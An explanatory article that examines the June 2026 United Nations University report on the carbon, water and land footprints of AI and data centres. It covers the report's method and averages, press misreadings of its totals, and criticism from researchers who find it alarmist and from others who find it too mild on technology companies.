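# The United Nations University report on AI's environmental footprint (June 2026)

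## What the United Nations University published in June 2026

On 3 June 2026 a United Nations research institute in Canada published a 56-page report, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026). It estimates the greenhouse gas emissions, water use and land use that come with generating electricity for data centres, which are buildings full of computers that store data and run AI, video streaming, online shopping and other software. It estimates that data centres used 448 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about a fifth of it for AI. On current trends they could use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, with AI's share rising to about two fifths. The carbon, water and land totals that newspapers quoted most were each calculated by multiplying that 2030 figure by a global average.

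### The institute and its standing

The United Nations University Institute for Water, Environment and Health (UNU-INWEH), headquartered in Richmond Hill, Ontario, published the report. It is one of 13 institutes of the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's academic arm. The report has six authors, led by Miriam Aczel, a researcher at the institute. The title page also names Kaveh Madani, the institute's director, who led the investigation, and Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector and a UN under-secretary-general. Their names on the report do not mean that the UN's member states endorsed it.

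The report is research, not a decision by governments, and it binds nobody. Headlines about a "UN report" obscure this. The General Assembly created the university, but its founding text, United Nations University's *UNU Charter* (1973), guarantees it autonomy and academic freedom, including a free choice of subjects and methods. The 12 appointed members of its governing council serve as individuals. The report has still had some influence. On 23 June, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on AI companies to disclose their carbon, water and land footprints, and United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) credits the report's recommendations as the inspiration.

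The United Nations University is funded from outside the UN's regular budget. According to the magazine UN Today, almost all its money comes from endowment income and host-country contributions, supplemented by project funding. Canada hosts UNU-INWEH, which the Canadian government set up by agreement in 1996 and still supports. The entry for the current grant, Global Affairs Canada's *UNU-INWEH 2025-2030*, shows $20 million for February 2025 to March 2030 and lists "flagship reports" among the activities to be funded. The report includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect Canada's views. One of its findings is unflattering to Canada, since it puts the water footprint of a kilowatt-hour from the country's hydropower-heavy grid at more than double the global average.

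### How a data centre turns electricity into computation and heat

A computer chip holds billions of microscopic switches that electricity turns on and off. The on-off patterns represent numbers, and the chip computes by changing one pattern into another according to fixed rules. AI repeats the same simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, so it runs mostly on graphics processors, which do many calculations at once and were first built for video games and film-making. Training a large model takes thousands of these processors. In the Science Media Centre's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030*, a collection of expert comments for New Zealand journalists, University of Auckland computer scientist Ulrich Speidel compares each processor to a domestic oven. He says it draws several kilowatts and, unlike an oven, runs continuously.

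Nearly all the electricity that the equipment consumes ends up as heat, according to ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency organisation. Operators must remove this heat or the chips will fail. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, expects this to get harder. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a single rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could by 2027 have the peak power demand of 65 households. Operators of such a rack would have to remove as much heat as 30 gas boilers give off.

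Some operators cool servers by blowing air across them. Others pipe water or another liquid past them, and many then let some of the water evaporate, which removes a lot of heat with little electricity. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, servers use about 60% of a modern data centre's electricity on average, while cooling uses from 7% at efficient large sites to over 30% at less efficient ones run by individual companies.

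Electricity use on this scale is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A kilowatt-hour is what a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour, and a terawatt-hour is a billion of those. An American household uses roughly 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year by the IEA's figures, so one terawatt-hour would supply about 80,000 households for a year. Aczel and colleagues instead compare with home electricity use in Sub-Saharan Africa, which they put at 130 kilowatt-hours per person a year, so that one terawatt-hour supplies 7.7 million people. Both conversions are correct, but the choice between them strongly affects how large a number seems. The 448 TWh of 2025 would supply some 37 million American households for a year, or every home in Sub-Saharan Africa for more than two and a half years.

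AI uses electricity in two phases. *Training* is the one-time computation that produces a model. For weeks or months, thousands of chips process a huge body of text or images and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output is good enough. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer requests. Each request uses very little electricity, but requests arrive continuously. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 1.3 gigawatt-hours over 34 days (a gigawatt-hour is a thousandth of a terawatt-hour). People now send ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, some 2.5 billion prompts a day. At the 0.42 watt-hours per prompt that Aczel and colleagues assume, about thirty hours of prompts use as much electricity as GPT-3's whole training. Later models took far more electricity to train. OpenAI has published no figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates of 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours would equal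 roughly two months of prompts at the same rate. For AI as a whole, Aczel and colleagues adopt an estimate that inference accounts for 80 to 90% of the energy.

### Carbon, water and land footprints

An environmental footprint is the part of an environmental burden that an analyst assigns to a product or activity, wherever the burden falls. The carbon footprint of electricity is the greenhouse gas from generating it, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which puts methane and other gases on the same scale as carbon dioxide. The water footprint is the water used to generate it, in litres. The land footprint is the land that power plants, reservoirs and fuel extraction occupy.

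In a picture caption, Aczel and colleagues estimate the footprint of a typical AI-generated image. The image takes 2.9 watt-hours of electricity, enough to light a 10-watt bulb for 17 minutes. They attribute to it 1.22 grams of CO2e, 28.6 millilitres of water (about two tablespoons) and 0.45 square centimetres of land (less than a fingernail). They calculate these figures by multiplying the electricity by a world-average *footprint intensity*, which is the carbon, water or land attributed to one kilowatt-hour. The same image made on Brazil's grid would have a smaller carbon footprint but nearly three times the water and land footprints.

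Water needs more care than the other two, because people measure it in different ways and often leave out which one they mean.

*Withdrawal* is water taken from a river, lake or aquifer, whether or not it is returned. *Consumption* is water that the local basin loses, mostly by evaporation. Some power stations draw in river water, run it once past their hot machinery and return it slightly warmer. This "once-through" cooling has the highest withdrawal rates of any method, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). If such a plant takes in 100 litres and returns 99, it withdraws 100 litres and consumes one. A cooling tower that takes in 100 litres and evaporates 80 withdraws the same amount but consumes 80 times as much. Evaporation from hydropower reservoirs can also count as consumption.

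*On-site water use* is the water a data centre itself uses, mainly for cooling. Microsoft's complex at Middenmeer in the Netherlands consumed about 84 million litres in 2021, a year of severe drought according to Aczel and colleagues. Earlier estimates had ranged from 12 to 20 million litres. *Electricity-related water use* is the water attributed to generating the power a data centre buys. This can be large even when a site consumes no water itself. The data centre described in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of what it takes to develop language models, cools its machines with a closed loop that evaporates no water, so all of its water consumption happens at power plants.

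Most sites use water both on-site and through their electricity supply, and one amount can be much larger than the other. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) puts the on-site water for training GPT-3 at roughly 700,000 litres and the total, including electricity, at 5.4 million litres. The power supply therefore accounted for nearly nine tenths of the water. Both figures can be correct for the same training run, depending on whether the water used for electricity is counted.

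### What the authors counted and what they only described

The report's footprint totals cover only electricity generation. Aczel and colleagues take the electricity used by a prompt, a model or all the world's data centres and calculate the carbon, water and land footprints of generating it. The totals exclude on-site cooling water, the mining of copper, lithium and rare earths, chip manufacturing, and the disposal of worn-out hardware. The report discusses mining, disposal and cooling at some length, with photographs of miners in the Congo and shrinking reservoirs in Mexico, and near the end it lists direct cooling, mineral extraction and the hardware's end of life among the impacts not included in the footprints. Aczel and colleagues also give a figure for electronic waste, up to 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030, but it is not part of the footprint calculation.

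The report's water footprint for a data centre includes the water used to supply its electricity, but not the water used for cooling on site. If an operator in a dry region replaces evaporative cooling towers with fans, which save water on site but need more electricity, the data centre's footprint rises even though it takes less water from the local river. This accounting suits the report's purpose of comparing electricity supplies, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular town will run short of water.

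The report defines the water footprint of a kilowatt-hour as coming from "electricity production and cooling", and a reader could easily misread "cooling" as the cooling of the data centre. The Science Media Centre made this mistake in its summary, telling New Zealand's journalists that the figure was for water used to cool AI data centres.

### The press release and the news

The institute announced its findings the same day, and *UN Scientists* (2026), from UNRIC, a UN information centre for Europe, reproduces the full press release. According to the release, by 2030 data centres will use nearly three times as much electricity as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria combined. The associated water footprint will equal the basic domestic needs of the 1.3 billion people of Sub-Saharan Africa, and the land footprint will be about twice the size of the Jakarta metropolitan area. Also according to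 the release, low-carbon power can still have a large water or land footprint, and efficiency alone will not contain the growth. Madani adds that the report "is not a case against artificial intelligence" and calls for responsible use.

News coverage focused mostly on the report's comparisons. The Associated Press story, which the Atlanta radio station WABE ran as *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*, compared data centres with whole countries. It misprinted the 2030 projection as 935 TWh. Its reporters noted that the study had excluded the water used to cool data centres, and quoted Fengqi You, an energy engineer at Cornell University who was not involved in the study, as saying the public "should be concerned, but not panicked." Axios' *Sobering numbers on data centers' resource needs* opened with the researchers' criticism of a "carbon-only lens"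 before turning to the comparisons. It also cited a Bank of America analysis in which about 75% of water use occurs off site, in power generation and hardware manufacturing.

A more serious error was to attribute the totals for all data centres to AI alone. The press release's subtitle equates "AI's water use" with the needs of 1.3 billion people, but that comparison is based on the 9.3 trillion litres for all the world's data centres. For AI alone, Aczel and colleagues project 3.7 trillion litres, the basic needs of a little over 500 million people, and 378 TWh of electricity. UN News repeated the error in a story that ran as Global Issues' *AI's environmental costs threaten water, land and climate* (2026). The headline of Turnbull-McRae's *AI could consume up 3% of world's electricity the UN warns* (2026) makes the same error with electricity, since 3% is the projected share for all data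 centres. Reuters' *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030* (2026) distinguished AI's use from the total for all data centres.

Aczel and colleagues argue that anyone judging AI's environmental impact must consider carbon, water and land together, because a gain in one can hide a loss in another. Scrimgeour (2026), a researcher at the Maxim Institute, a New Zealand think tank, argues in *Is the AI water panic real?* that the report's totals are misleading because they count water that nobody could have used otherwise as data centre use, and that AI's real water use is moderate and manageable. Other critics broadly accept the numbers but think Aczel and colleagues ask too little of the companies. Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington told the Science Media Centre that the report overlooks how strongly AI firms depend on ever-growing use to earn back their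 investments. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, in Science Media Centre Spain's *A UN report details the increasingly serious consequences of AI* (2026), says it does not adequately address the power that a few companies hold over the decisions.

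## The authors' case: judge AI by carbon, water and land together

Aczel and colleagues start from the fact that AI depends on physical resources. Producing the text and pictures that users see on a screen takes "concrete, copper, silicon, lithium, water, land, and carbon", and above all power stations. One of their examples is Clover, a coal-fired plant in Virginia that will now stay open until 2045 as demand from data centres grows. They also argue that these environmental effects need to be measured early, because a poor choice of site or fuel is hard to reverse once companies have built data centres and power supplies and whole economies have come to depend on them.

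### Why carbon alone is not enough

Most assessments of AI's environmental impact count only carbon. The authors' central claim is that this hides other impacts, because some power sources that emit little carbon use a lot of water or land. Their main example is bioenergy, the burning of wood, crops or organic waste. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 72% on average, but multiplies the water footprint by more than 30 and the land footprint by 100. A company that reported only its carbon would record this as a great improvement, even though the plantations might leave less water for people who share a river with them. A tonne of greenhouse gas warms the climate equally wherever it is emitted, but the effects of using water and land depend on how scarce they are locally, which a carbon total doesn't show.

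The report claims only that low-carbon power is not automatically low-water or low-land. One counterexample is enough to establish that, and bioenergy is a clear one. Aczel goes further in the press release that UNRIC reproduced, where she says the team was most surprised by "how often" the greenest-looking choices for carbon turn out worse for water or land. That claim about frequency also needs evidence on wind, solar and nuclear power.

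A data centre's footprint depends on its location because each grid has its own mix of energy sources. Among the 20 places with the most data centres, Hong Kong's electricity has a carbon footprint 43% above the world average and a water footprint at least 43% below it. Sweden, with its nuclear and hydroelectric plants, is roughly 90% below average on carbon but 110% above on water and at least double the average on land. If a company moved a data centre from Hong Kong to Sweden and kept the same machines, each kilowatt-hour would, on the authors' figures, come with about 560 grams less CO2e and 15 to 17 litres more water. Not every country has such a trade-off, and the United States is below the world average on all three footprints. The authors conclude that choosing a site for a data centre is an environmental decision and that carbon figures alone are a poor basis for it.

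Running finished models takes most of AI's energy, 80 to 90% by the authors' estimate, so they want regulators to pay as much attention to everyday products as to the training of giant models. (*AI data centres’ electricity use nears country-scale levels, finds report* (Chua, 2026), in the magazine Physics World, misreports this figure as a share of all data centres' energy.) Generating a picture takes far more electricity than generating a sentence, and a long, high-resolution video takes far more than a picture. Companies often set the length of an answer or the resolution of a video for the user. *The overlooked environmental footprint of increasing Internet use* (Obringer, Rachunok and colleagues, 2021), which Madani co-wrote, made a similar argument about video streaming. It suggested that companies should not offer high-definition video without users' consent, and that people in online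 meetings could turn their cameras off.

The authors agree that engineers keep finding ways to do each task with less electricity, but doubt that this will reduce AI's total footprint. They cite the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that England burned more coal after its engines became more efficient, because coal power became cheaper and people found more uses for it. The authors expect cheaper AI to have the same effect. The report says that total impacts "may still rise", while Madani says in the press release that extra use makes the footprint "far bigger than what we save through efficiency gains". Neither document measures how much extra AI use efficiency has caused, so the argument rests on the historical precedent and on forecasts of growth. The authors propose combining efficiency with budgets that cap kilowatt-hours, hours of processor time, or tokens,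 the fragments of words in which language models read and write.

Finally, AI often benefits different people from those who bear its burdens. A data centre may serve users on another continent while straining water, land and air for people nearby. The host country gains jobs, tax revenue and control over an important technology, but people living near the data centre may see little of this. Countries without data centres avoid those local pressures but have to rent computing power from abroad, and some of them mine minerals for the hardware or take it in once it is discarded. Mir Matin, one of the authors, warns in the press release that unless this changes, AI will follow a familiar pattern of burdens and benefits falling in different places.

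Madani says the report does not oppose AI itself, which is consistent with this argument. He describes AI as a transformation that is improving the lives of billions of people, and the report's stated aim is "not to slow progress, but to align innovation with stewardship". The authors do want limits, however, and a cap on electricity or on the length of answers would restrict some uses of AI. Madani's reassurance therefore applies to the technology as a whole, but not to every use of it.

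### How the authors calculate a footprint

For the everyday use of AI, the authors multiply three numbers:

environmental impact = energy per query × number of queries × footprint intensity of the grid

They apply this formula to ChatGPT. At 0.42 watt-hours per prompt and 2.5 billion prompts a day, ChatGPT uses 383 gigawatt-hours a year. Multiplying by the average carbon, water and land footprints of a kilowatt-hour gives about 160,000 tonnes of CO2e, 3.8 billion litres of water and 5.9 square kilometres of land. People can change each term in the formula. Developers and users affect the energy per query, users affect the number of queries, and whoever chooses the data centre's site affects the footprint of each kilowatt-hour.

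For whole data centres, the authors simply take total electricity figures from outside forecasters and multiply them by a world-average intensity. This produces the headline totals, both for all data centres and for AI alone.

| | All data centres, 2025 | AI alone, 2025 | All data centres, 2030 | AI alone, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 448 | 93 | 945 | 378 |
| Carbon (million tonnes CO2e) | 189 | 40 | 399 | 158 |
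| Water (trillion litres) | 4.5 | 0.9 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Land (km²) | 6,900 | 1,400 | 14,500 | 5,700 |

Aczel and colleagues do not give the three world averages in their text, but they can be calculated by dividing each total by the 945 TWh (945 billion kilowatt-hours) for 2030. The 399 million tonnes of CO2e comes to 422 grams per kilowatt-hour. The water total, given more exactly in the body of the report as 9.32 trillion litres, comes to 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour. The 14,500 square kilometres of land comes to 153 square centimetres per kilowatt-hour, about the area of a postcard.

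The same division for 2025 gives 422 grams, 10.0 litres and 154 square centimetres per kilowatt-hour. The small difference in water looks like imprecise rounding, since 9.9 litres would make the 2025 total 4.4 trillion litres instead of 4.5.

The authors used the same averages for both years, so all three footprints roughly double by 2030 only because electricity use does. The calculation leaves out any change in how the world generates power. If grids become cleaner by 2030, the carbon estimate of 399 million tonnes will be too high. The water and land estimates could be too high or too low, depending on which sources replace coal and gas.

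A world average also leaves out location, which the authors consider decisive. Nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States, where the water footprint of a kilowatt-hour is between 43% and 66% below the world average. If half of the 945 TWh came from the American grid and the rest from an average one, the water total would be between 6.2 and 7.3 trillion litres, well below 9.3 trillion. This is only a rough check, because a country's share of data centres may differ from its share of the electricity they use, but it shows how much the choice of average matters.

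Two of the authors had earlier taken location into account in work on Bitcoin, a digital currency that takes large amounts of computing to run. *The environmental footprint of bitcoin mining across the globe* (Chamanara, Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, 2023) provided the peer-reviewed data for a UN report published on the same day, Chamanara and Madani's *The Hidden Environmental Cost of Cryptocurrency* (2023). The UN report describes the method, which multiplies the electricity that Bitcoin uses in each country by that country's footprint values. According to AGU's *Bitcoin mining has “very worrying” impacts on land and water*, a release from the study's publisher, the UN report also contains data that the journal's reviewers had not checked.

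### Where the averages come from

The authors cite six publications for their world averages, all co-written by Madani. Two are the Bitcoin publications. The others cover data centres' water use (2015), electricity in the European Union (2019), electricity in the Middle East and North Africa (2020), and the Internet (2021). The six are not independent confirmations, though it is reasonable for an author to reuse earlier work, and the underlying measurements mostly come from other research groups.

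In an earlier paper from the group, *The Water Footprint of Data Centers*, Ristic, Madani and Makuch (2015) estimated a footprint of 1,047 to 151,061 cubic metres per terajoule, or 3.8 to 544 litres per kilowatt-hour. Their estimate included on-site cooling, which the 2026 totals leave out, but most of the water came from generating electricity. They wrote that uncertainty about the water footprints of different energy sources made a full assessment "very challenging". The 2026 report's figure of 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour is close to the bottom of their range.

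*The relative aggregate footprint of electricity generation technologies in the European Union*, a 2019 paper by Ristic, Mahlooji and colleagues, shows most clearly how such factors are derived. The researchers collected published values for 11 ways of generating electricity. Most of the carbon values came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate-science body, and the water and land values came from separate academic studies. Where the literature gave a range, the researchers kept it. Converted to litres per kilowatt-hour, the water footprint runs from 0.3 to 7.6 for coal, from 72 to 230 for biomass, and from 1.1 to 3,060 for hydropower, whose highest value is about 2,800 times its lowest.

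No source in their table other than hydropower and biomass goes above 8 litres per kilowatt-hour, so those two must raise the world average of 9.9 considerably. The average also depends heavily on the hydropower value the authors chose, because hydropower supplies roughly a seventh of the world's electricity. Raising that value by 10 litres per kilowatt-hour would add about 1.4 trillion litres to the 2030 total for data centres.

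To account for this uncertainty, Ristic and colleagues ranked the 11 technologies by drawing values at random from the ranges 100,000 times, instead of using one value for each. They also gave more weight to a resource where it was scarce. On their scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better, large-scale hydropower scored 58 in Latvia, which has plenty of water, and 92 in Spain, which is short of it. The 2026 totals are not weighted by scarcity, so a litre of water counts the same in Latvia as in Spain. Ristic and colleagues warned in 2019 that their global ranges did not account for local conditions such as climate and regulation.

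Some of the 2026 figures agree with this table. The central carbon values are 820 grams for coal and 230 for biomass, which is 72% lower, and the water values are consistent with a more than thirtyfold rise. The land figures do not fit. In the 2019 table, biomass takes 144 to 218 square centimetres per kilowatt-hour, and no other source takes more than 31. For the world average to be 153, biomass would have to supply about two thirds of the world's electricity, but it supplies only a few per cent. The 2026 report also puts the land footprint of British electricity at more than four times the world average, or over 600 square centimetres, which is nearly three times the 2019 maximum for biomass. Aczel and colleagues must have used other, much larger land values.

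The 2021 Internet paper is a more likely origin. Obringer and colleagues estimated that storing and transmitting the world's Internet data caused 97 million tonnes of CO2e, with a water footprint of 2.6 trillion litres and a land footprint of 3,400 square kilometres. That is 35 square metres of land per tonne of CO2e, compared with 36 for the 2026 totals. The water figures are also fairly close, at about 27,000 litres per tonne in the older paper and 23,000 in the newer report. Proportions this similar suggest a shared set of values, though they do not prove it. Obringer and colleagues say little in the article about how they arrived at their values. They describe "a simple footprint calculation approach" based on proxy variables, which stand in for quantities that are hard to measure directly, and leave the assumptions to a supplement. In *Paper Notes*, his comments on the article, Mytton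 supposed that most of what was worth reading was in the supplement.

Obringer and colleagues did print their ranges. A gigabyte of Internet data had a carbon footprint of 28 to 63 grams, a land footprint of 0.7 to 20 square centimetres and a water footprint of 0.1 to 35 litres. The highest estimate was a little over twice the lowest for carbon, nearly 30 times for land and 350 times for water. The estimates are therefore least precise for land and water, the two footprints the authors want people to consider alongside carbon.

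The 2026 report gives its totals as single figures, without ranges, so readers cannot tell how much less uncertain they are than these older figures. The uncertainty is certainly smaller, because a world average covers thousands of power plants and the extremes partly cancel out. The remaining uncertainty affects the argument as well as the totals. If the value for hydropower is high, a grid like Sweden's or Brazil's has a far larger water footprint than one that runs on coal. But at the lowest value in the 2019 table, 1.1 litres, hydropower uses less water than many coal plants, and most of the conflict between saving carbon and saving water disappears for those grids.

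## The critics' cases: misleading totals, and too little asked of companies

Critics attacked the report from opposite sides within a month of its publication. Some thought its totals made a manageable use of water look like an emergency. Others took the problem more seriously and complained that the report asked too little of technology companies. The two groups shared some objections, especially to the comparison with Sub-Saharan Africa. Other experts approved of the report. Verónica Bolón-Canedo, a computer scientist at the University of A Coruña, told Science Media Centre Spain that it was "a solid piece of work".

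### Totals that alarm more than they inform

Scrimgeour's article appeared on 28 June 2026 on the website of the New Zealand broadcaster TVNZ. His main argument is that an analyst who lists both the hydropower a data centre uses and the water behind it counts the same impact twice. A dam receives a fixed amount of water, which carries on downstream whether the operator runs it through the turbines or lets it spill past them. If a data centre on that grid closed, the operator would sell the electricity to someone else or let the water go by unused, and nobody would gain any water for drinking or irrigation. The data centre therefore takes electricity from other people, not water.

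This reasoning works only for hydropower. Power stations cooled by evaporation lose more water when they generate more, so using less of their electricity saves water. But the world average behind the report's water total depends heavily on hydropower, so a good part of that total may depend on whether Scrimgeour is right.

He also objects that water is local, so an extra litre in a Swedish reservoir is no use to a poor African household that walks to a well. Aczel and colleagues also argue that the effects of water use depend on local scarcity, so Scrimgeour's objection to their global total rests on a premise they share. He accepts that some places are short of water, including parts of the United States that have managed it badly, but thinks ordinary regulation and water rights can deal with that.

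Several hydrologists who do not dispute the report's concern for the environment also dislike the African comparison. *Gut gemeint, schlecht gerechnet* ("Well meant, badly calculated"; Glismann, 2026), an article on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, features two of them. Thorsten Wagener of the University of Potsdam would rather compare a data centre with other industrial water users in the same place. Martina Flörke of Ruhr University Bochum says that comparing global water consumption with African needs serves no purpose and will not stop anyone building data centres in Africa. Helen Rutter, a New Zealand hydrogeologist, was milder. She told the Science Media Centre that such comparisons give a sense of scale, but that somebody still has to assess each project's local effect.

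How large the water total seems depends heavily on how much water each person is assumed to use. The 9.3 trillion litres for all data centres would meet the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people at about 20 litres each a day. It would also supply drinking water to everyone on Earth for 1.6 years, at two litres each a day. But an average American uses about 1,600 litres a day when food, goods and electricity are included, and at that rate the total would cover only 16 million people.

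Scrimgeour prefers to compare AI with farming, and describes 3.7 trillion litres as little more than double what California uses to grow almonds. But he opens by mistakenly equating that figure with the needs of 1.3 billion people. The 3.7 trillion litres is for AI alone, while the 1.3 billion people correspond to the total for all data centres. The mistake makes AI's water use sound worse than the report's figures do, so it hardly helps his case. The total for all data centres is about five times what California uses to grow almonds. The mistake doesn't affect his argument about hydropower.

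TVNZ paired Scrimgeour's article with an opposing one, *Dire warnings on AI's water use*, by Turnbull-McRae (2026), a law lecturer at the University of Waikato. She makes the same mistake as the Science Media Centre, writing that AI could deplete more water "for cooling" than the world's population needs to drink. Scrimgeour had predicted that most people would misread the figure this way.

Much of his case had an American precedent in Andy Masley's *The AI water issue is fake*, which argued that people misjudge AI's water use because they compare an industry with a household. The post predates the UN report, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted its main figures in October 2025. Masley estimates that American data centres consumed 200 to 250 million gallons of freshwater a day in 2023, about 0.2% of national consumption. Only 50 million gallons of that was used on site for cooling.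 If AI accounted for a fifth of the data centres' work, its on-site use was 0.008% of national consumption, and tenfold growth by 2030 would bring it to 0.08%.

National shares can hide local strain, so Masley also looks at particular counties. Developers are building many data centres in Maricopa County, a desert area of Arizona. The county's golf courses use 29 billion gallons of water a year, about thirty times as much as all the data centres in Arizona. He estimates that the golf courses bring in a fiftieth as much tax revenue per gallon as data centres do. He found one place, Newton County in Georgia, where a data centre had helped to push up water bills.

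Masley limits his argument to the United States, saying he knows less about other countries, and leaves out electricity, where he thinks the problems are "very real". He has also acknowledged that his comparison with the steel industry relied on a source that mistook water withdrawal for water consumption.

A correction that both men like to cite shows why the local figures still matter. In her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre in Chile would use a thousand times as much water as a city of 88,000 people. Masley traced this to a confusion between litres and cubic metres, and Hao had the book corrected. Scrimgeour mentions only the thousandfold error. On the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley put the figure, after adjustments, at 10 to 20% of the city's water use. He called this significant, though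 other industries use as much. A city would want to discuss it before granting a permit.

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, has a broader objection than Scrimgeour's, one that applies to coal and nuclear power as much as to hydropower. He told Undark (2025) he was increasingly convinced that water used at power stations does not belong in a data centre's footprint, because people don't usually count it for other industries. A comparison that includes this water for data centres but not for golf courses overstates the data centres' relative water use. Counting it for every industry would also fix the inconsistency.

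To put ChatGPT's electricity use in perspective, Ulrich Speidel of the University of Auckland told the Science Media Centre that the report's figure of 383 gigawatt-hours a year is less than a tenth of the output of either Huntly or Manapouri, two New Zealand power stations that "aren't that grunty by international standards". But ChatGPT's prompts are a tiny part of AI's electricity use, and Speidel takes the total for 2030 more seriously. He puts it at 374 terawatt-hours, close to the report's 378, and says it would require another 45,000 megawatts of generating capacity, or about 40 Huntlys.

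He adds that 45,000 megawatts is only 15% of the solar capacity China installed in a year. The comparison is too reassuring because plants of that capacity would have to run almost without a break to produce 374 TWh, and solar panels produce nothing at night. Solar would need several times that capacity. However, AI already used 93 TWh in 2025, so not all of the 374 TWh would be new demand.

Other critics also call for proportion but do not dispute the totals. Wolfgang Maaß, a business informatics professor quoted in Saarland University's *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Maaß Analyzes UN Report on the Environmental Footprint* (2026), finds the figures plausible in size but hard to reproduce. He says AI's energy use is real and growing but is not currently the dominant climate issue. Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University objects to blaming AI for the whole burden of digital infrastructure.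 Milton's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns*, which quotes Hussain, does this itself when it attributes the 945 TWh for all data centres to AI alone.

### Too mild on the companies

The German critics wanted better numbers and firmer demands. Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments for journalists, asked eight researchers to assess the report, and Glismann drew on their statements in his article of 8 June. The researchers found the report a helpful introduction to an important subject, but they also thought that it was superficial, that its methods were hard to follow and that it had too few comparisons with other sectors.

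David Kappel of Bielefeld University says the authors stress the land that renewable energy takes up but largely ignore the land used for fossil fuels. He also says they don't discuss solar power, though it does well on most measures and has grown very fast, and that they rely on 2015 figures for the energy mix. If so, their averages miss a decade of new solar panels, which matters in a report that warns about the side effects of low-carbon power.

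The hydrologists object to the water total. Flörke could not tell from the report how the water data were sourced. Wagener and Petra Döll of Goethe University Frankfurt say the report does not separate water consumption from withdrawal. If the 9.3 trillion litres includes water that is later returned, it overstates how much rivers and aquifers lose. Scrimgeour's point about dams is an example of the same problem.

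Jens Gröger of the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, accepts the projected doubling of carbon emissions because the projection starts from International Energy Agency data, but he does not accept extrapolating from a few academic case studies of single answers and images to billions of daily uses. His objection weakens the report's ChatGPT figures but not its headline totals, which do not depend on them.

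Two researchers worry that the report lags behind the technology. Alex Hernandez of the Canadian AI institute Mila thinks its figures may be too low because some data came from older models such as GPT-4, according to The Nation Thailand's *AI boom could strain global water and power supplies by 2030*. Albert Bifet of the University of Waikato told the Science Media Centre that the report does not mention AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and may use a model at each one. Agents could multiply the work that data centres do, though Bifet thinks they could also relieve the problem if they ran on people's own devices.

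Gröger's sharpest criticism is political. He says the report never names the companies that profit most from the AI boom, among them Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and proposes no ways to limit their power or hold them to account. Instead, it gives software developers and consumers tips on shrinking their personal footprints.

Madani's publicity for the report gives this some support. In an Associated Press story that WABE ran, he advised people to keep their prompts short and drop the extra "please". The story also cited the report's estimate that cutting the words in requests by 30% would reduce energy use by 25%, saving as much electricity as about 700,000 people in Africa use in a year. That saving, a quarter of ChatGPT's annual electricity, is about 96 gigawatt-hours, or roughly a thousandth of the report's estimate of AI's electricity use in 2025.

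The report also calls for routine environmental disclosure and planning by governments, so it is unfair to say that it addresses only users. *UN urges AI firms to come clean on their environmental costs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that António Guterres called on AI companies later in June to disclose those costs and switch to clean power. Companies are not obliged to comply. Gröger agrees with the report that they publish too little, and an example from Oregon suggests that pressure on a named company can help. In 2022 a city there fought a newspaper in court for months to keep a Google data centre's water use secret. After the case, according to Undark, Google began publishing such figures.

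Alistair Knott criticizes AI companies' dependence on growth as a reason AI use keeps rising. The report does cover the money involved, and Digiworld News' *UN University calls for urgent, multi-stakeholder action* gives its figures, which include more than $2.5 trillion of spending on AI this year. Knott thinks companies can earn this back only by expanding the market ever faster. They could also raise prices, but his point about incentives still holds. The report asks for shorter answers and less wasteful use, and a business that needs growth has good reason to encourage the opposite. Knott would let elected governments decide how much AI the world needs, and would like some of them to build public language models of their own.

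Alfonso Valencia also thinks the report lacks an account of corporate power. He told Science Media Centre Spain that he found Pope Leo XIV's recent encyclical more comprehensive on the subject. He would have liked the report to distinguish between uses of AI as well, such as medical research and mass-produced entertainment. Without that distinction, it is hard to say which uses a government should limit.

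Sameer Shah, who teaches a university course on society and sustainability, questions the value of measuring water use at all if nobody asks whom the water should serve. His October 2026 article in Water Alternatives, *Improving “water efficiency” of data centres is a red herring*, discusses footprint studies in general. He calls such studies useful but says they encourage people to see water use as a technical problem that better cooling can solve. Companies then advertise their improvements, as Microsoft's chief executive did in June when he said that a state-of-the-art data centre uses about as much water in a year as a single restaurant. Shah fears that companies will use such gains to justify building faster. He also doubts that more efficient cooling will win over residents, because those who object to a data centre's water use are often objecting to a larger change in their community,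 and many also worry about inequality, social isolation and cybersecurity.

### Replies from the authors and the industry

Madani has defended the report in interviews, telling Democracy Now! on 12 June that the aim was to remind people that "there's some physics to all of this". In Live Science he presented water as a choice between farming and data centres. A town dividing a limited supply does face that choice, but it is less clear at a dam, where the same water can turn a turbine and then irrigate a field downstream.

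He came closer to Scrimgeour's argument when he told the Associated Press that data centres running on renewable power use up the supply of clean electricity, so other customers get dirtier power. Scrimgeour likewise thinks the real harm in using hydropower is that someone else goes without it. But by that reasoning, the damage is the carbon emitted and some cooling water used by the coal or gas plant that replaces the hydropower, and it is a mistake to count the water in the reservoir.

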